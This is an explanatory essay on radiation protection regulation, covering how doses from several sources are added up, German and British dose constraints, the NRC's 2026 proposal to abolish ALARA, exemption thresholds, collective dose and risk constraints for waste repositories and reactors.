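The commission assumes that the invented person spends at most 7,000 of the year's 8,760 hours indoors and at most 2,000 outdoors, so nobody can reach both limits. Another 200 hours may be spent in the corridors, waiting rooms and changing rooms of clinics and surgeries, where X-ray machines operate nearby. Food counts only if local land or water could produce it. Someone with an allotment is therefore often a better representative person than someone who shops at a supermarket.

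**Sources to ignore.** Nobody can list every source in Germany and abroad that sends a trace of radiation to a particular house, so the sum needs a stopping rule. The commission would let regulators ignore any source that gives less than several tens of microsieverts (µSv) a year, where 1,000 µSv make 1 mSv. They could also ignore sources that together account for less than 10% of the total. Distance provides further grounds:

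| Kind of exposure | Ignore the source beyond |
|---|---|
| Direct radiation from nuclear power plants and other nuclear facilities | 500 m |
| Direct radiation from other facilities | 100 m |
| Man-made material released to the air at an effective height above 100 m | 5,000 m |
| Man-made material released to the air lower down | 500 m |

The effective height is the height of the chimney plus how far the warm gas rises above it. The distance is longer for a tall chimney because its material comes down further away. The table has no distance for rivers.

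The rule for small sources lets regulators leave out doses that add up. Thirty sources at 0.03 mSv each would give a person 0.9 mSv, and a regulator could leave out all of them, though one house rarely has that many nearby. The 10% rule does not prevent this, because it gives regulators another reason to leave sources out and does not limit the total they may leave out. Regulators could turn it into a limit on the total, but they would then have to estimate the small doses that the rule was meant to let them ignore.

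Some of the other omissions are larger. The commission leaves out drinking water from public supplies because a separate rule already limits its dose to about 0.1 mSv a year, including natural radioactivity. It also leaves out soil contaminated by earlier licensed discharges, because that counts as an existing situation. And the directive lets countries exempt an industry that handles naturally radioactive material at doses of up to 1 mSv a year, which is the whole limit. A person could therefore pass the test and still receive more than 1 mSv a year from human activities.

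**Consistent estimates.** German regulators had two official ways to calculate a dose. Under the rules for nuclear plants, they assumed that a person stood permanently at the worst spot, took all their food from there and ate an unusually large amount of every kind of food at once. That last assumption alone overstates total consumption by an average factor of 2.6. Under the guide for old mining sites, they used realistic exposure times and average diets, and assumed that only half of a person's food was local.

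The pessimistic and realistic methods may each be defensible alone, but adding their results gives a meaningless total. Suppose a family receives 0.1 mSv from a nuclear plant and 0.6 mSv from a nearby mine dump. If the plant's dose is estimated at 0.5 mSv under the pessimistic rules and the dump's is correctly estimated at 0.6 mSv under the realistic guide, the calculated total is 1.1 mSv, which exceeds the limit, while the true total is 0.7 mSv. A mixed sum can also be too low, because the realistic estimate may understate the dose to a family that grows all its own vegetables.

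The commission called it unacceptable to add up inconsistent estimates and compare the result with a limit. It asked for a single set of rules for natural and man-made radioactivity, which regulators would apply in two stages. They would start with a cautious estimate, and if that came out below 1 mSv they could stop, because the true dose should be lower. If it came out above 1 mSv, only a realistic estimate for the particular case could establish that someone had exceeded the limit. The commission also proposed checking the model by entering natural background levels and seeing whether it reproduces the natural dose.

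Even good dose estimates can be hard to add up if they are for different people. Sellafield Ltd estimates that past and current activities at its site gave the representative adult on the coast 44 µSv in 2025, including 32 µSv from time spent on beaches and 11 µSv from seafood. It reports that the regulators put the site's contribution at 18 µSv. The company says the estimates differ because the regulators used data on all sources, while its own assessment covers only Sellafield.

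*RIFE 29, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2023* describes how British regulators choose the representative person. They draw up profiles of what local people eat and where they spend their time, calculate the dose for each, and choose the profile with the highest dose. That person may be someone who eats a lot of shellfish if the regulators count every source, but someone who spends long hours on the beach if the company counts only its own site. Both results can be right, but anyone who added the company's 44 µSv to the highest dose from the Whitehaven residues might be adding the doses of two different people.

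### A person cannot be in two places at once

Where sources do not overlap, the German Commission on Radiological Protection has a neat argument that the sum can never exceed the strongest source. Suppose a person would receive 0.3 mSv by spending the whole year beside one source, and 0.2 mSv by spending it beside another, and that the two are too far apart to reach the same spot. Half a year at each gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 mSv. No way of dividing the year gives more than 0.3 mSv. In general, if f(i) is the fraction of the year spent at source i and D(i) is the dose for a full year there, then

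Σ f(i) × D(i) ≤ the largest D(i)

because the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. The total is a weighted average, and an average is never larger than its largest member. The same reasoning works for breathing, since air inhaled in one place is not inhaled in another, and for food, since a person can eat their fill only once.

The sources being separate is a better reason for optimism than one source being dominant, because it doesn't require assuming which source is strongest. A hundred sources would be no worse than one if they really were separate.

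But this argument applies only to one route of exposure at a time. A person can live beside one source and eat vegetables grown beside another. If the first gives 0.3 mSv from outside the body and the second gives 0.3 mSv through food, the total is 0.6 mSv, even though neither source affects the land around the other. Living near one source does not reduce the dose from food grown near the other, so the safe bound on the total is the sum of the largest external, inhaled and swallowed doses.

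The dose estimates for all the sources also need to share one set of hours. Suppose five hospitals each calculated the dose to a visitor who spends 200 hours a year in their corridors. One person could spend 200 hours in each, or 1,000 hours in total, and receive all five doses in full. The commission avoids this problem by giving its representative person a single allowance of 200 hours for all such places. Separate operators who each made a realistic estimate for their own visitors would not avoid it unless someone compared their assumptions.

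### Whether constraints can secure the limit

It would be much easier if regulators made the constraints small enough to add up to no more than 1 mSv, because nobody would then need to calculate anyone's total. The German ministry had a similar idea. In its request, it noted that Article 6 of the directive requires constraints for the public to be compatible with the limit on the sum of doses to the same person, and suggested that constraints could therefore help to secure the limit.

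The German Commission on Radiological Protection advised against relying on per-source constraints. Its main objection is that nobody knows how many sources there will be. A general constraint that guaranteed the limit would have to be 0.25 mSv if four sources could expose the same person and 0.1 mSv if ten could, and each new source might force regulators to lower it for existing plants. The number of future AI developers is just as uncertain. The commission also objects that a constraint guides an operator in optimising its own plant, but no operator controls the plant next door, so none can guarantee that the total dose to people nearby stays within the limit. The commission therefore regards constraints purely as tools for optimisation, and advised the government not to write constraints for members of the public into law.

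The uncertainty about numbers is a strong objection to a single national figure, but a weaker one to a figure that the authority sets for each source when it grants the licence, which Article 6 also permits. At that point the authority can find out which sources already reach the people nearby. If those people receive 0.5 mSv, it can hold a new plant to 0.3 mSv and keep 0.2 mSv in reserve. This keeps the total within the limit, but early applicants use most of the allowed dose, and the last may find none left, however clean its plant.

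Operators cannot add up the doses because they do not control the other sources, but a public authority can. According to the commission, protection against all sources together is possible if the law requires it, the authority has the necessary information and there are rules for calculating the dose. The ICRP observes that workers are easier to protect in this respect because management usually knows about all the relevant sources and can control them.

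What Article 6 requires depends on what "compatible" means. On a strict reading, the constraints on all the sources that reach one person must add up to no more than 1 mSv, so a standard constraint of 0.3 mSv is compatible only where at most three sources reach the same person. On a loose reading, each constraint only has to be below the limit, which adds almost nothing because a constraint is below the limit by definition. The German advice gives Article 6 little effect and satisfies Article 12 by calculating the total dose directly. That seems the sounder approach, provided someone actually does the calculation.

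### German and British figures

Under the German ordinance in force in 2015, a facility's discharges could give a person at most 0.3 mSv a year through the air and 0.3 mSv through water, or 0.6 mSv in total. The German commission acknowledged that these legal limits had the nature of constraints. A separate cap of 1 mSv applied to the facility's discharges and direct radiation together.

England uses the same 0.3 mSv differently. The Environment Agency's guidance, *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, updated in May 2024, applies it to the combined dose from a new source's discharges and direct radiation. A second constraint limits the dose from any single site's discharges to 0.5 mSv. The guidance attributes both numbers to the European directive, but the German commission's account of Article 6 contains no figures.

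| | Germany, under the 2015 ordinance | England |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges | 0.3 mSv through air and 0.3 mSv through water | 0.5 mSv from any single site |
| Discharges and direct radiation together | 1 mSv from a facility | 0.3 mSv from a new source |
| Legal force | Limits | Constraints for the planning stage, with exceptions |
| Other sources nearby | Earlier contamination from other plants counts | Sources on the same site share the 0.5 mSv |

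The site constraint, in the last row, applies most directly to the total dose. Four new units on one English site could each meet the source constraint and together give a neighbour 1.2 mSv, but the site constraint would cap the dose from their discharges at 0.5 mSv. It does not cover a second site nearby. If two sites exposed the same people and each used its full 0.5 mSv, their discharges would use up the whole dose limit, without counting direct radiation.

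The German rule required an applicant to take account of contamination from other plants. If plants upstream already gave local people 0.1 mSv through the water, a new plant would in effect have 0.2 mSv left. The rule therefore worked like a small version of the total cap that covered only discharges.

The two countries also give constraints a different standing. English guidance says that doses "shall" be below the limits and "in general should" be below the constraints, with exceptions where compliance is impracticable, so an English constraint is softer than a German legal limit. Yet *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009), official advice from the Health Protection Agency, describes a constraint as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable options for protection. That is a firmer role than the German commission wanted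 constraints to have.

Germany has since adopted a new radiation protection act and ordinance, which took effect at the end of 2018, according to the Fachverband für Strahlenschutz (2021), a professional association. The public limit is still 1 mSv a year (leaflet from the Fachverband für Strahlenschutz, 2026).

### What people near nuclear sites receive

Most published totals are partly modelled. Man-made discharges are generally too small for laboratories to detect in the surrounding air, soil or food, so German regulators usually measure what leaves the chimney or pipe and calculate how much reaches people. British regulators combine environmental samples with surveys of local habits. The Environment Agency's *Radioactivity in food and the environment 2023 24* (2025) lists new surveys around Sellafield, Hartlepool and Hinkley Point.

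The British results come out every autumn. In 2024 the representative person near the sites that make or reprocess nuclear fuel received at most 0.22 mSv, or 22% of the limit. SEPA's *Radioactivity in Scotland's environment remains well within strict safety limits* (2025) puts the highest dose in Scotland at about 0.02 mSv, received by someone who ate food grown near Dounreay, a former centre of reactor research. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, 84% of it natural. The regulators released the results for 2025 on 29 October 2026. The series appears on the Environment Agency's page *Radioactivity in food and the environment (RIFE) report* (2018), which describes exposure near nuclear and other sites as low and within the limits.

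German figures are lower still. The German Commission on Radiological Protection cites a government report to parliament, according to which direct radiation and discharges from nuclear facilities gave less than 10 µSv a year at the worst spots. That is less than 1% of the limit, even with pessimistic assumptions and contamination from other facilities included.

These totals show that people near the assessed sites are well within the limit, but they are much weaker evidence that constraints keep the sum within the limit. If nobody near a British fuel site receives more than 0.22 mSv in total, then no single source there gives anyone 0.3 mSv, and the problem of a fourth plant pushing the total over the limit doesn't arise. Testing the constraints would require a place where four or more sources each gave the same people a dose close to their constraint. Cumbria comes closest in the British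 figures, and regulators there deal with the overlap by adding up the doses from the sources.

Still, the rules may be the reason each source gives a low dose. The ICRP credits optimisation with large reductions in worker and public doses over the past decades. That is plausible, but the ICRP is judging its own system, and better technology or the closure of old plants might have lowered doses anyway. If the ICRP is right, pressure on each source to go below its constraint keeps the total dose low without anyone having to divide up the limit.

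The low figures are also least informative about the places where a high total is most likely. The report to parliament gives only an average dose, again below 10 µSv, for the use of radiation in German research, technology and homes, and nothing on people with higher exposure. It has no figures for discharges from industries that handle naturally radioactive material, many of which the directive was about to include in the total for the first time.

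## Reducing doses below the constraint, and doses too small to regulate

If people near nuclear sites receive low doses because operators keep reducing doses below their constraints, the scheme depends on that practice, which the ICRP now calls optimisation, at least as much as on its two caps. The idea is older than the constraint. In 1959 the ICRP was already asking for doses "as low as practicable", which later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. American licensees have a legal duty to follow ALARA, but in July 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing that duty.

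### Choosing among the permitted options

Optimisation starts with a list of workable ways to build or run the source. The planner discards any that would give someone a dose above the constraint. For each remaining option, the planner estimates the harm its radiation would still do and adds the cost of the protection. The planner then picks the option with the lowest total. The operator repeats this when costs, techniques or the surrounding population change.

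Comparing harm with cost requires putting a dollar value on radiation dose. The NRC uses $5,200 per person-rem of collective dose, in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. The NRC calculates this value by multiplying what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death by the cancer risk per unit of dose. At the standard cancer risk of 5% per sievert, it comes to about $10.4 million for each death prevented.

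Suppose a plant will run for 40 years near 1,000 people, who on average receive a quarter of the dose of the most exposed neighbour. The constraint is 0.3 mSv a year, and the engineers have four designs:

| Design | Highest yearly dose | Collective dose over 40 years | Value of the harm | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 mSv | 4.0 person-Sv | $2.08m | $0 | $2.08m |
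| B | 0.20 mSv | 2.0 person-Sv | $1.04m | $0.30m | $1.34m |
| C | 0.08 mSv | 0.8 person-Sv | $0.42m | $0.60m | $1.02m |
| D | 0.03 mSv | 0.3 person-Sv | $0.16m | $3.00m | $3.16m |

The constraint rules out A, and C has the lowest total of the rest. D would give lower doses, but moving from C to D costs $2.4 million and prevents an expected 0.025 cancer deaths, or $96 million per death prevented. Spending that money almost anywhere else would save more lives. B comfortably meets the constraint, but a company that treated the constraint as a target and stopped at B would miss the step to C, which costs only $5 million per death prevented.

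In this example, a planner comparing only totals would have rejected A even without a constraint. But if only 50 people lived nearby, the harm from A would be valued at about $100,000, less than the cost of B's protection. The planner would then choose A and leave someone with a dose of 0.4 mSv a year, which the constraint prohibits.

The answer also depends heavily on the price. At ten times the NRC's figure, D is slightly better than C. If a new filter cut the cost of D to $0.8 million before construction began, D would be the best option at the NRC's figure too.

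### The American proposal to abolish ALARA

The NRC complains that licensees have been using the wrong price for avoiding a dose. It reports that what they will spend to avoid a given dose varies widely, and that their benchmarks are generally far above its own figure. The rule sets no clear point at which licensees can stop reducing doses, and in the NRC's account the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that they will use any available means to do so, partly because they fear enforcement.

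Five years earlier, the NRC had rejected petitions that asked it, among other things, to drop ALARA, explaining that licensees had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. It still reads the rule that way but doubts that another clarification would change practice for long. The Department of Energy, most of whose work the NRC does not regulate, went further and dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* mentions an Idaho National Laboratory report that argued for abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limits. The NRC accepted the first suggestion but kept the general public limit at 100 mrem (1 mSv) a year.

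The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which protective measures become stricter as expected doses pass fixed thresholds. The approach includes two existing requirements, training for workers who may receive 100 mrem in a year and individual monitoring for those who may receive 500 mrem.

The graded approach aims to keep doses within the limit, whereas optimisation seeks any worthwhile reduction, even below the limit. Under the linear model, cutting a dose from 90 to 80 mrem prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 110 to 100. The NRC keeps that model but holds that reductions below the public limit are not necessary for safety in themselves and serve only to maintain a margin.

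The NRC plans to issue guidance that would let licensees skip the analysis when the highest projected dose to the public is below 25 mrem (0.25 mSv) a year. At or above that level, they would compare the cost of further protection with the $5,200 price. Licensees could propose other methods.

The ICRP's usual maximum constraint is 0.3 mSv, so most of the range in which it wants planners to optimise is below the dose at which American licensees would have to start optimising. In the example above, a company could build design B without considering C.

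A cut-off can make sense even on the linear model, because analysis also costs money. At the NRC's price, a dose of 20 mrem a year to one person does $104 of harm annually, which would hardly pay for a morning of an engineer's time. The same dose to each of 10,000 people does about $1 million of harm a year. The proposed threshold treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the highest individual dose.

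**Discharges.** Under the current rules, many licensees must keep the dose from their air emissions to the most exposed member of the public below a constraint of 10 mrem a year. The proposal would raise this to 25 mrem and use the same figure in the design objectives for power reactor discharges. Operators could choose to keep the old constraint.

An operator below 25 mrem would only have to collect data each year and keep it for inspectors. At 25 mrem or more, it would also have to report to the NRC annually and consider corrective measures that were worth their cost. If no measure was worth its cost, the operator could propose a higher constraint, as long as the new constraint stayed below the public limit of 100 mrem. An applicant for a new plant could do the same from the start.

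So the constraint would trigger a calculation, which is close to how the ICRP wants operators to respond when a dose exceeds a constraint. The weakness is that an operator could then be allowed a constraint of, say, 90 mrem, which would leave almost no room under the public limit for its neighbours' doses from other sources. Even without such exceptions, the public limit has room for ten sources at 10 mrem but only four at 25 mrem.

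The NRC defends the new figure by comparing risks. Seventy years at 10 mrem a year adds 0.035 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and 70 years at 25 mrem a year adds about 0.09, both small compared with the ordinary risk. The NRC also argues that the old figure gave too little weight to the uncertainty of estimates at low doses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must also find that the rules provide the "ample margin of safety" required by the Clean Air Act. When it accepted the NRC's rules under that standard, it relied on studies of 412 facilities. Most gave nobody more than 1 mrem a year, and none gave anyone more than 10. Those findings suggest that few people would receive 25 mrem a year under the new constraint, but also that the old one was not much of a burden.

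**Exceptions to the limits.** The proposal would make the dose limits easier to exceed, although the general numbers would stay the same, as the NRC's chairman, Nieh, stresses in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*. Any licensee could apply for a higher public limit, and the proposal would remove the present 500 mrem ceiling on such requests. A worker could receive up to twice the yearly limit by using dose left over from recent years, as long as the five-year total stayed within 25 rem (250 mSv).

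The NRC would also delete a rule that limits the dose in areas open to the public to 2 mrem in any one hour. It considers the rule redundant because the yearly limit already applies.

### Savings, critics and actual doses

The NRC expects the proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. State regulators and the NRC would save a little under $1 million more. In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff and appointees, divides the industry's savings among more than 17,000 licences and gets about $560 each. The network doubts that such a sum will produce a nuclear revival. The average is a poor guide to what any single licensee would save, since a reactor and a small clinic each hold a licence, but the total is small for an industry whose electricity alone is worth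 over $40 billion a year.

The network's more serious complaint is that the NRC never estimated the harm. The draft regulatory analysis lists greater public and worker exposure among the benefits of the rule, with health effects "of unknown magnitude that is expected to be minimal". The network argues that the NRC must either accept the linear model and count the additional cancers, or reject the model and publish its evidence.

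At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, roughly 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel out the rule's measured savings of $10.5 million a year. The standard coefficient converts that dose into about one additional cancer death a year. To reach it, about 130,000 people would each have to receive an extra 15 mrem a year, the difference between the old and new air constraints. Given the EPA's findings, air emissions alone seem unlikely to add that much. Worker doses are harder to predict, and the comparison leaves out any benefit from faster licensing, which the NRC did not quantify.

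The NRC hopes mainly for faster licensing. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that Nieh expects little to change at existing large reactors but thinks developers of smaller ones could move faster with clearer requirements. The Environmental Protection Network asks for examples of reactors that ALARA has delayed. It also points out that if new designs are as safe as their developers claim, they should meet the existing rules more easily.

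The network would prefer better guidance on when to stop reducing doses. This is a good suggestion, because the fault the NRC describes is the lack of a stopping point, and the $5,200 price would supply one even if ALARA remained in the regulations. The network also points out that the NRC wants objective rules but would delete the hourly limit, which an inspector can check with a meter, and rely on yearly doses, which depend on assumptions about where people spend their time. On guidance, the NRC replies that as long as the law requires whatever is "reasonable", inspectors and licensees will keep disagreeing about what that means. That may be true, but the new rule would still require a judgement about which measures are justified above the threshold.

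In its announcement, the NRC (2026) describes the dose limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects. The workers' limit of 5 rem a year is hard to reconcile with that description, because the proposed rule cites 1 rem as the upper bound for any cancer threshold. The public limit of 0.1 rem fits it better.

A sudden rise in doses seems unlikely. The NRC argues that existing radiation protection programmes would already comply and would not have to change, and that licensees could still choose to do more. Existing plants also have their shielding and filters in place, and removing them would save little.

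However, the NRC acknowledges that workers rarely receive more than a small fraction of the limit because of protective measures "generally founded on ALARA practices". If so, present doses are weak evidence of what operators will do without the ALARA requirement. Some of the savings need not affect doses, such as the roughly 33,000 hours a year that the NRC expects industrial radiographers to save on paperwork. But savings from thinner shielding or less careful planning would raise doses, and new plants have the most freedom to make these savings.

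The proposal would make a slow rise in public doses harder to detect, because operators below 25 mrem would no longer have to report their discharges. The effect on workers should be easier to measure, because they wear dose badges.

As of September 2026, the rule was still a proposal. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

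### When regulators can ignore a source

Optimisation has to stop at some point, and some sources do not need it at all. A household smoke detector may contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium, but nobody needs a licence to install one, because such sources are exempt from some or all regulatory requirements.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the NEA set out the usual reasoning in joint guidance from 1988. They judged a yearly dose of some tens of microsieverts to be trivial because people seem to pay little attention to a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less, and because such a dose is small compared with the natural differences in background radiation from place to place.

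But one person may own or live near several exempt sources, so the guidance allowed each practice only about 10 µSv (1 mrem) a year. Someone exposed to a handful of practices would then still receive tens of microsieverts a year. At the standard risk coefficient, a dose of 10 µSv carries a 1 in 2 million risk of fatal cancer. Receiving that dose every year for 70 years raises the risk to about 1 in 29,000, which some people might not consider trivial.

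Under the guidance, a practice qualified for exemption if individual doses were low enough and each year of the practice caused a collective dose of no more than about 1 person-sievert across the population. That would allow 100,000 people to receive the full 10 µSv, with 0.05 expected deaths. If the collective dose was higher, the regulator could still grant an exemption after showing that control would not be worth its cost. The IAEA's current standards, published in 2014, keep the 10 µSv criterion but drop the 1 person-sievert figure. They instead allow exemption if the risk is too low to warrant control or if control would bring no net benefit. A product also has to be justified, so a trivial dose is not enough to exempt radioactive jewellery.

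The allowance for several sources is a guess about how many there will be. A person exposed to a hundred exempt sources at 10 µSv each would receive 1 mSv, the whole public limit. This is improbable, since most exempt products give far less than 10 µSv, but it is hard to check because nobody has to report exempt sources. The German rules for leaving small sources out of a total have the same weakness, and a cut-off that exempts small AI developers might have it too.

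The NRC's 25 mrem threshold is 25 times the exemption level. The two are not equivalent, because the threshold would not exempt anyone from licensing or the dose limits. But it lacks a collective dose test like the one from 1988.

### Whether tiny doses add up to deaths

Suppose a plant releases a long-lived radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere and gives everyone on Earth 0.01 µSv a year for the next 10,000 years. Natural background radiation gives a person 240,000 times as much each year, and the yearly dose from the gas carries a 1 in 2 billion risk of death for any one person. But 8 billion people together receive 80 person-sieverts a year. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that would cause 4 deaths a year, or 40,000 over the whole period.

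The ICRP has good reasons to warn against such totals. One is that they rely on a very large extrapolation. The nuclear worker study found a clear association down to 50 mGy, which is about 70,000 times the 0.7 µSv a person would accumulate from the gas in 70 years. Another is that nobody knows how many people will be alive in 8,000 years, or whether cancer will still kill them. A figure of 40,000 deaths would also be the same whether they occurred in one town next year or all over the world across 400 generations.

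But Publication 77, the 1997 ICRP document on radioactive waste that gave the 0.3 mSv constraint, also states that regulators should not ignore doses merely because they are small. If they did, an operator could remove its harm from the calculation by building a taller chimney, which would spread the same material among more people in smaller doses. On the linear model, the expected number of deaths might not fall.

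The Environmental Protection Network points out that everyone already receives some radiation, so a threshold for harm below that level would not make an additional dose harmless. This argument does not rule out a threshold above that level, in which case a tiny addition would not harm most people.

Both ICRP positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of collective dose. The figure of 40,000 deaths should not be relied on as a forecast. But collective dose can still help compare two designs, even when the risk estimate is poor, provided that the regulator considers doses in the near and distant future separately.

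Suppose a $200 million filter would capture half of the gas. In the first century, it would prevent 4,000 person-sieverts, worth about $2.1 billion at the NRC's price. The filter would be worth buying even if the true risk were a tenth of the standard estimate, without counting anyone born after that century. If the risk at such doses were zero, the money would be wasted, and a regulator who thought this likely could reasonably reject the filter. But the size of the individual dose doesn't settle whether to buy it. The individual dose of 0.01 µSv a year is far below both the 10 µSv exemption criterion and the NRC's proposed threshold, although the collective dose is many times the old limit of 1 person-sievert.

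## Risk constraints for accidents that may never happen

Dose limits are a poor fit for accidents, because an accident could give some people a very large dose but any particular one will probably never happen.

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would give its nearest neighbour 500 mSv. In almost every year the neighbour receives nothing from accidents, and the plant complies with the 1 mSv limit. If the accident happens, the neighbour receives 500 times the limit, and by then the limit is no help. A reactor with a 1 in 100 chance of the same accident would also comply in most years, so compliance before an accident does not distinguish the safer plant from the more dangerous one. A planner can instead cap the probability of harm in advance.

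### Bounding a probability

ICRP's *Protection from Potential Exposure* (1993) separates normal exposure, which planners consider certain or almost certain, from potential exposure, which may not happen but can be assigned a probability. Potential exposures range from a worker walking into an irradiation room at the wrong moment to a major reactor accident or a leak from a waste repository in the distant future. The ICRP also includes theft and sabotage, but considers them less predictable and says they need a separate approach.

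Reducing normal exposure can increase potential exposure. An operator who stores long-lived waste instead of discharging it lowers the neighbours' doses today but leaves more material on site that an accident could release.

A risk constraint is an upper bound, set in advance, on the yearly probability that potential exposure from one source will kill a given person. The ICRP recommends 1 in 100,000 for members of the public and 2 in 10,000 for workers. It intends each risk constraint to carry about the same risk as the dose constraint for the same source. For workers, 5 mSv a year is roughly the highest average dose in certain types of well-run operation, and at 4% per sievert it carries a risk of 2 in 10,000. For the public, 0.3 mSv a year at 5% per sievert carries a risk of 1.5 in 100,000, which the ICRP treats as close enough to 1 in 100,000.

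The ICRP's 2007 recommendations set a numerical risk constraint for potential exposures from each source, but no numerical limit on a person's total risk from all sources. A 2006 IAEA standard comes closer. It treats the public limit of 1 mSv "or its risk equivalent" as a level that no one should exceed in the future. The equivalent risk would be 1 in 20,000 a year. But the standard relies on a constraint for each repository to keep people below that level.

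### A worked example for a repository

The ICRP first needed this approach for waste repositories, because nobody can know whether buried waste will reach anyone 5,000 years from now. Its *Principles for the Disposal of Solid Radioactive Waste* (1985) therefore extended the system of dose limitation to one of risk limitation.

The Health Protection Agency's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), official British advice, gives the calculation:

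R = γ × Σ p(i) × E(i)

R is a person's risk of harm from one year's exposure. p(i) is the probability of scenario i, and E(i) is the dose the person would receive that year if it happened. The coefficient γ converts dose into risk. The agency sets γ at 6% per sievert, slightly more than the usual 5%, because it also counts non-fatal cancer and hereditary disease.

Suppose planners foresee three possible states of a repository in some future year:

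| Scenario | Probability | Dose | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barriers work as designed and a little material seeps out | 0.989 | 0.02 mSv | 1.2 in a million |
| A seal has failed and material has reached a well | 0.01 | 5 mSv | 3.0 in a million |
| An earthquake has opened a path to the surface | 0.001 | 50 mSv | 3.0 in a million |
| Total | 1 | | 7.2 in a million |

The repository meets the constraint of 10 in a million. The probability-weighted average dose is 0.12 mSv, although no one would receive that amount in any of the scenarios.

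The total covers only the scenarios planners have thought of. One overlooked scenario with the same probability and dose as the earthquake would raise the total to 10.2 in a million, just above the constraint. The ICRP advises caution about any estimate of overall probability when many different events could start an accident, because planners cannot be sure they have listed them all.

The Health Protection Agency applies the constraint of 1 in 100,000 to a single disposal facility, once active management of the site has ended. The constraint limits the risk to a hypothetical person who lives where and when surface contamination is highest. At the agency's risk coefficient, it corresponds to about 0.15 mSv a year, so the agency also recommends a dose constraint of 0.15 mSv a year while a new facility is operating. Future generations would then get the same protection as the present one.

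As with a dose constraint, a repository must do more than meet the risk constraint, but exceeding it does not automatically rule the repository out. The developer can re-examine cautious assumptions or bring other evidence, and the agency allows more flexibility for estimates further into the future. It would have planners extend the calculation to about a million years, because material from a deep repository may take more than 10,000 years to reach the surface. A cut-off at 10,000 years would be simpler but could end the calculation before the risk peaked.

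The advice includes little on adding up risks across facilities. If the same natural events could affect another repository, the agency asks planners to consider the combined risk to the people concerned, but sets no number for it. A survey by the NEA (2019) found that countries also differ, both in their criteria for repositories and in how developers demonstrate compliance.

### One figure or two

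A developer can multiply each scenario's probability by its dose, add up the results and compare the total with 1 in 100,000, as in the example. *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013) calls this the aggregated approach. The developer can instead state each scenario's dose and probability separately and let the regulator judge them together. The regulator might compare the dose from the expected course of events with 0.3 mSv, then ask whether the less likely scenarios are unlikely enough.

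The combined figure is convenient because it gives a clear answer, but it treats very different dangers as equal. In the table, the failed seal and the earthquake contribute the same risk, though the earthquake gives ten times the dose.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two towns of 10,000 people each have a plant nearby. One plant gives every resident 0.2 mSv a year. The other gives them no dose, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill them all. Every resident has the same yearly risk of death from the plant, 1 in 100,000, so each town can expect an average of 0.1 deaths a year. The first town would have about one extra cancer death a decade, which doctors could not distinguish from other cancer deaths. The second would probably have no deaths from its plant for thousands of years, but a single accident would kill all 10,000 residents at once.

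The ICRP notes that keeping probability and dose apart often gives decision-makers more information. The Health Protection Agency wants developers to publish both alongside the combined figure. It also takes some scenarios out of the sum altogether:

- **Doses above 100 mSv.** Risk may no longer rise in proportion to dose, and higher doses can injure people directly, so developers should report these scenarios and their probabilities separately.
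- **People who dig into the waste by mistake.** Nobody can estimate how likely this is. For repositories near the surface, the agency instead gives a guideline for the resulting dose, of about 3 to 20 mSv a year. For deep ones it sets no figure and asks developers to explore a few scenarios.
- **Catastrophes that would do far more harm than the waste.** If a large meteorite strikes the site, radiation will be the least of the survivors' problems.

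In a consultation draft of its advice on deep repositories, the ICRP argues for the second exclusion on the grounds that science offers no basis for predicting what people will do in the far future. A probability of intrusion therefore should not go into the total that developers compare with a constraint. This seriously restricts the method, because a risk constraint works only where the probabilities are meaningful, and they are least meaningful for deliberate or unpredictable human acts.

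### What reactor safety goals cover

Reactors are easier to assess than repositories in one respect, because engineers have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. In probabilistic safety assessment, they trace the chains of failures that could lead to a release, estimate the probability of each chain and add up the probabilities.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compares the results with two levels. A risk above the basic safety level is unacceptable, and inspectors should not press for improvements if the risk is below the much lower regulatory focus level. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets both levels for several kinds of harm. The American goals date from 1986, when the NRC decided that reactor accidents should not raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, or their risk of dying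 of cancer, by more than 0.1%. In practice, the NRC mostly uses two simpler benchmarks, one for damage to the reactor core and one for a large release that happens before people nearby can escape.

| Event | Upper level per year | Level below which ONR inspectors do not seek improvements | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: an accident kills a given person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | One site, by implication |
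| Britain: someone off the site could receive over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | One facility |
| Britain: radiation from accidents kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | One site |
| United States: core damage | 1 in 10,000 | None | One reactor |
| United States: large early release | 1 in 100,000 | None | One reactor |

ONR's levels guide its inspectors and are not legal limits. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An old plant may keep running above a basic safety level if the operator can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. ONR warns against treating the lower levels as targets, but designers have used such levels that way. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* describes safety objectives for its UK EPR reactor set at the regulator's "broadly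 acceptable" level.

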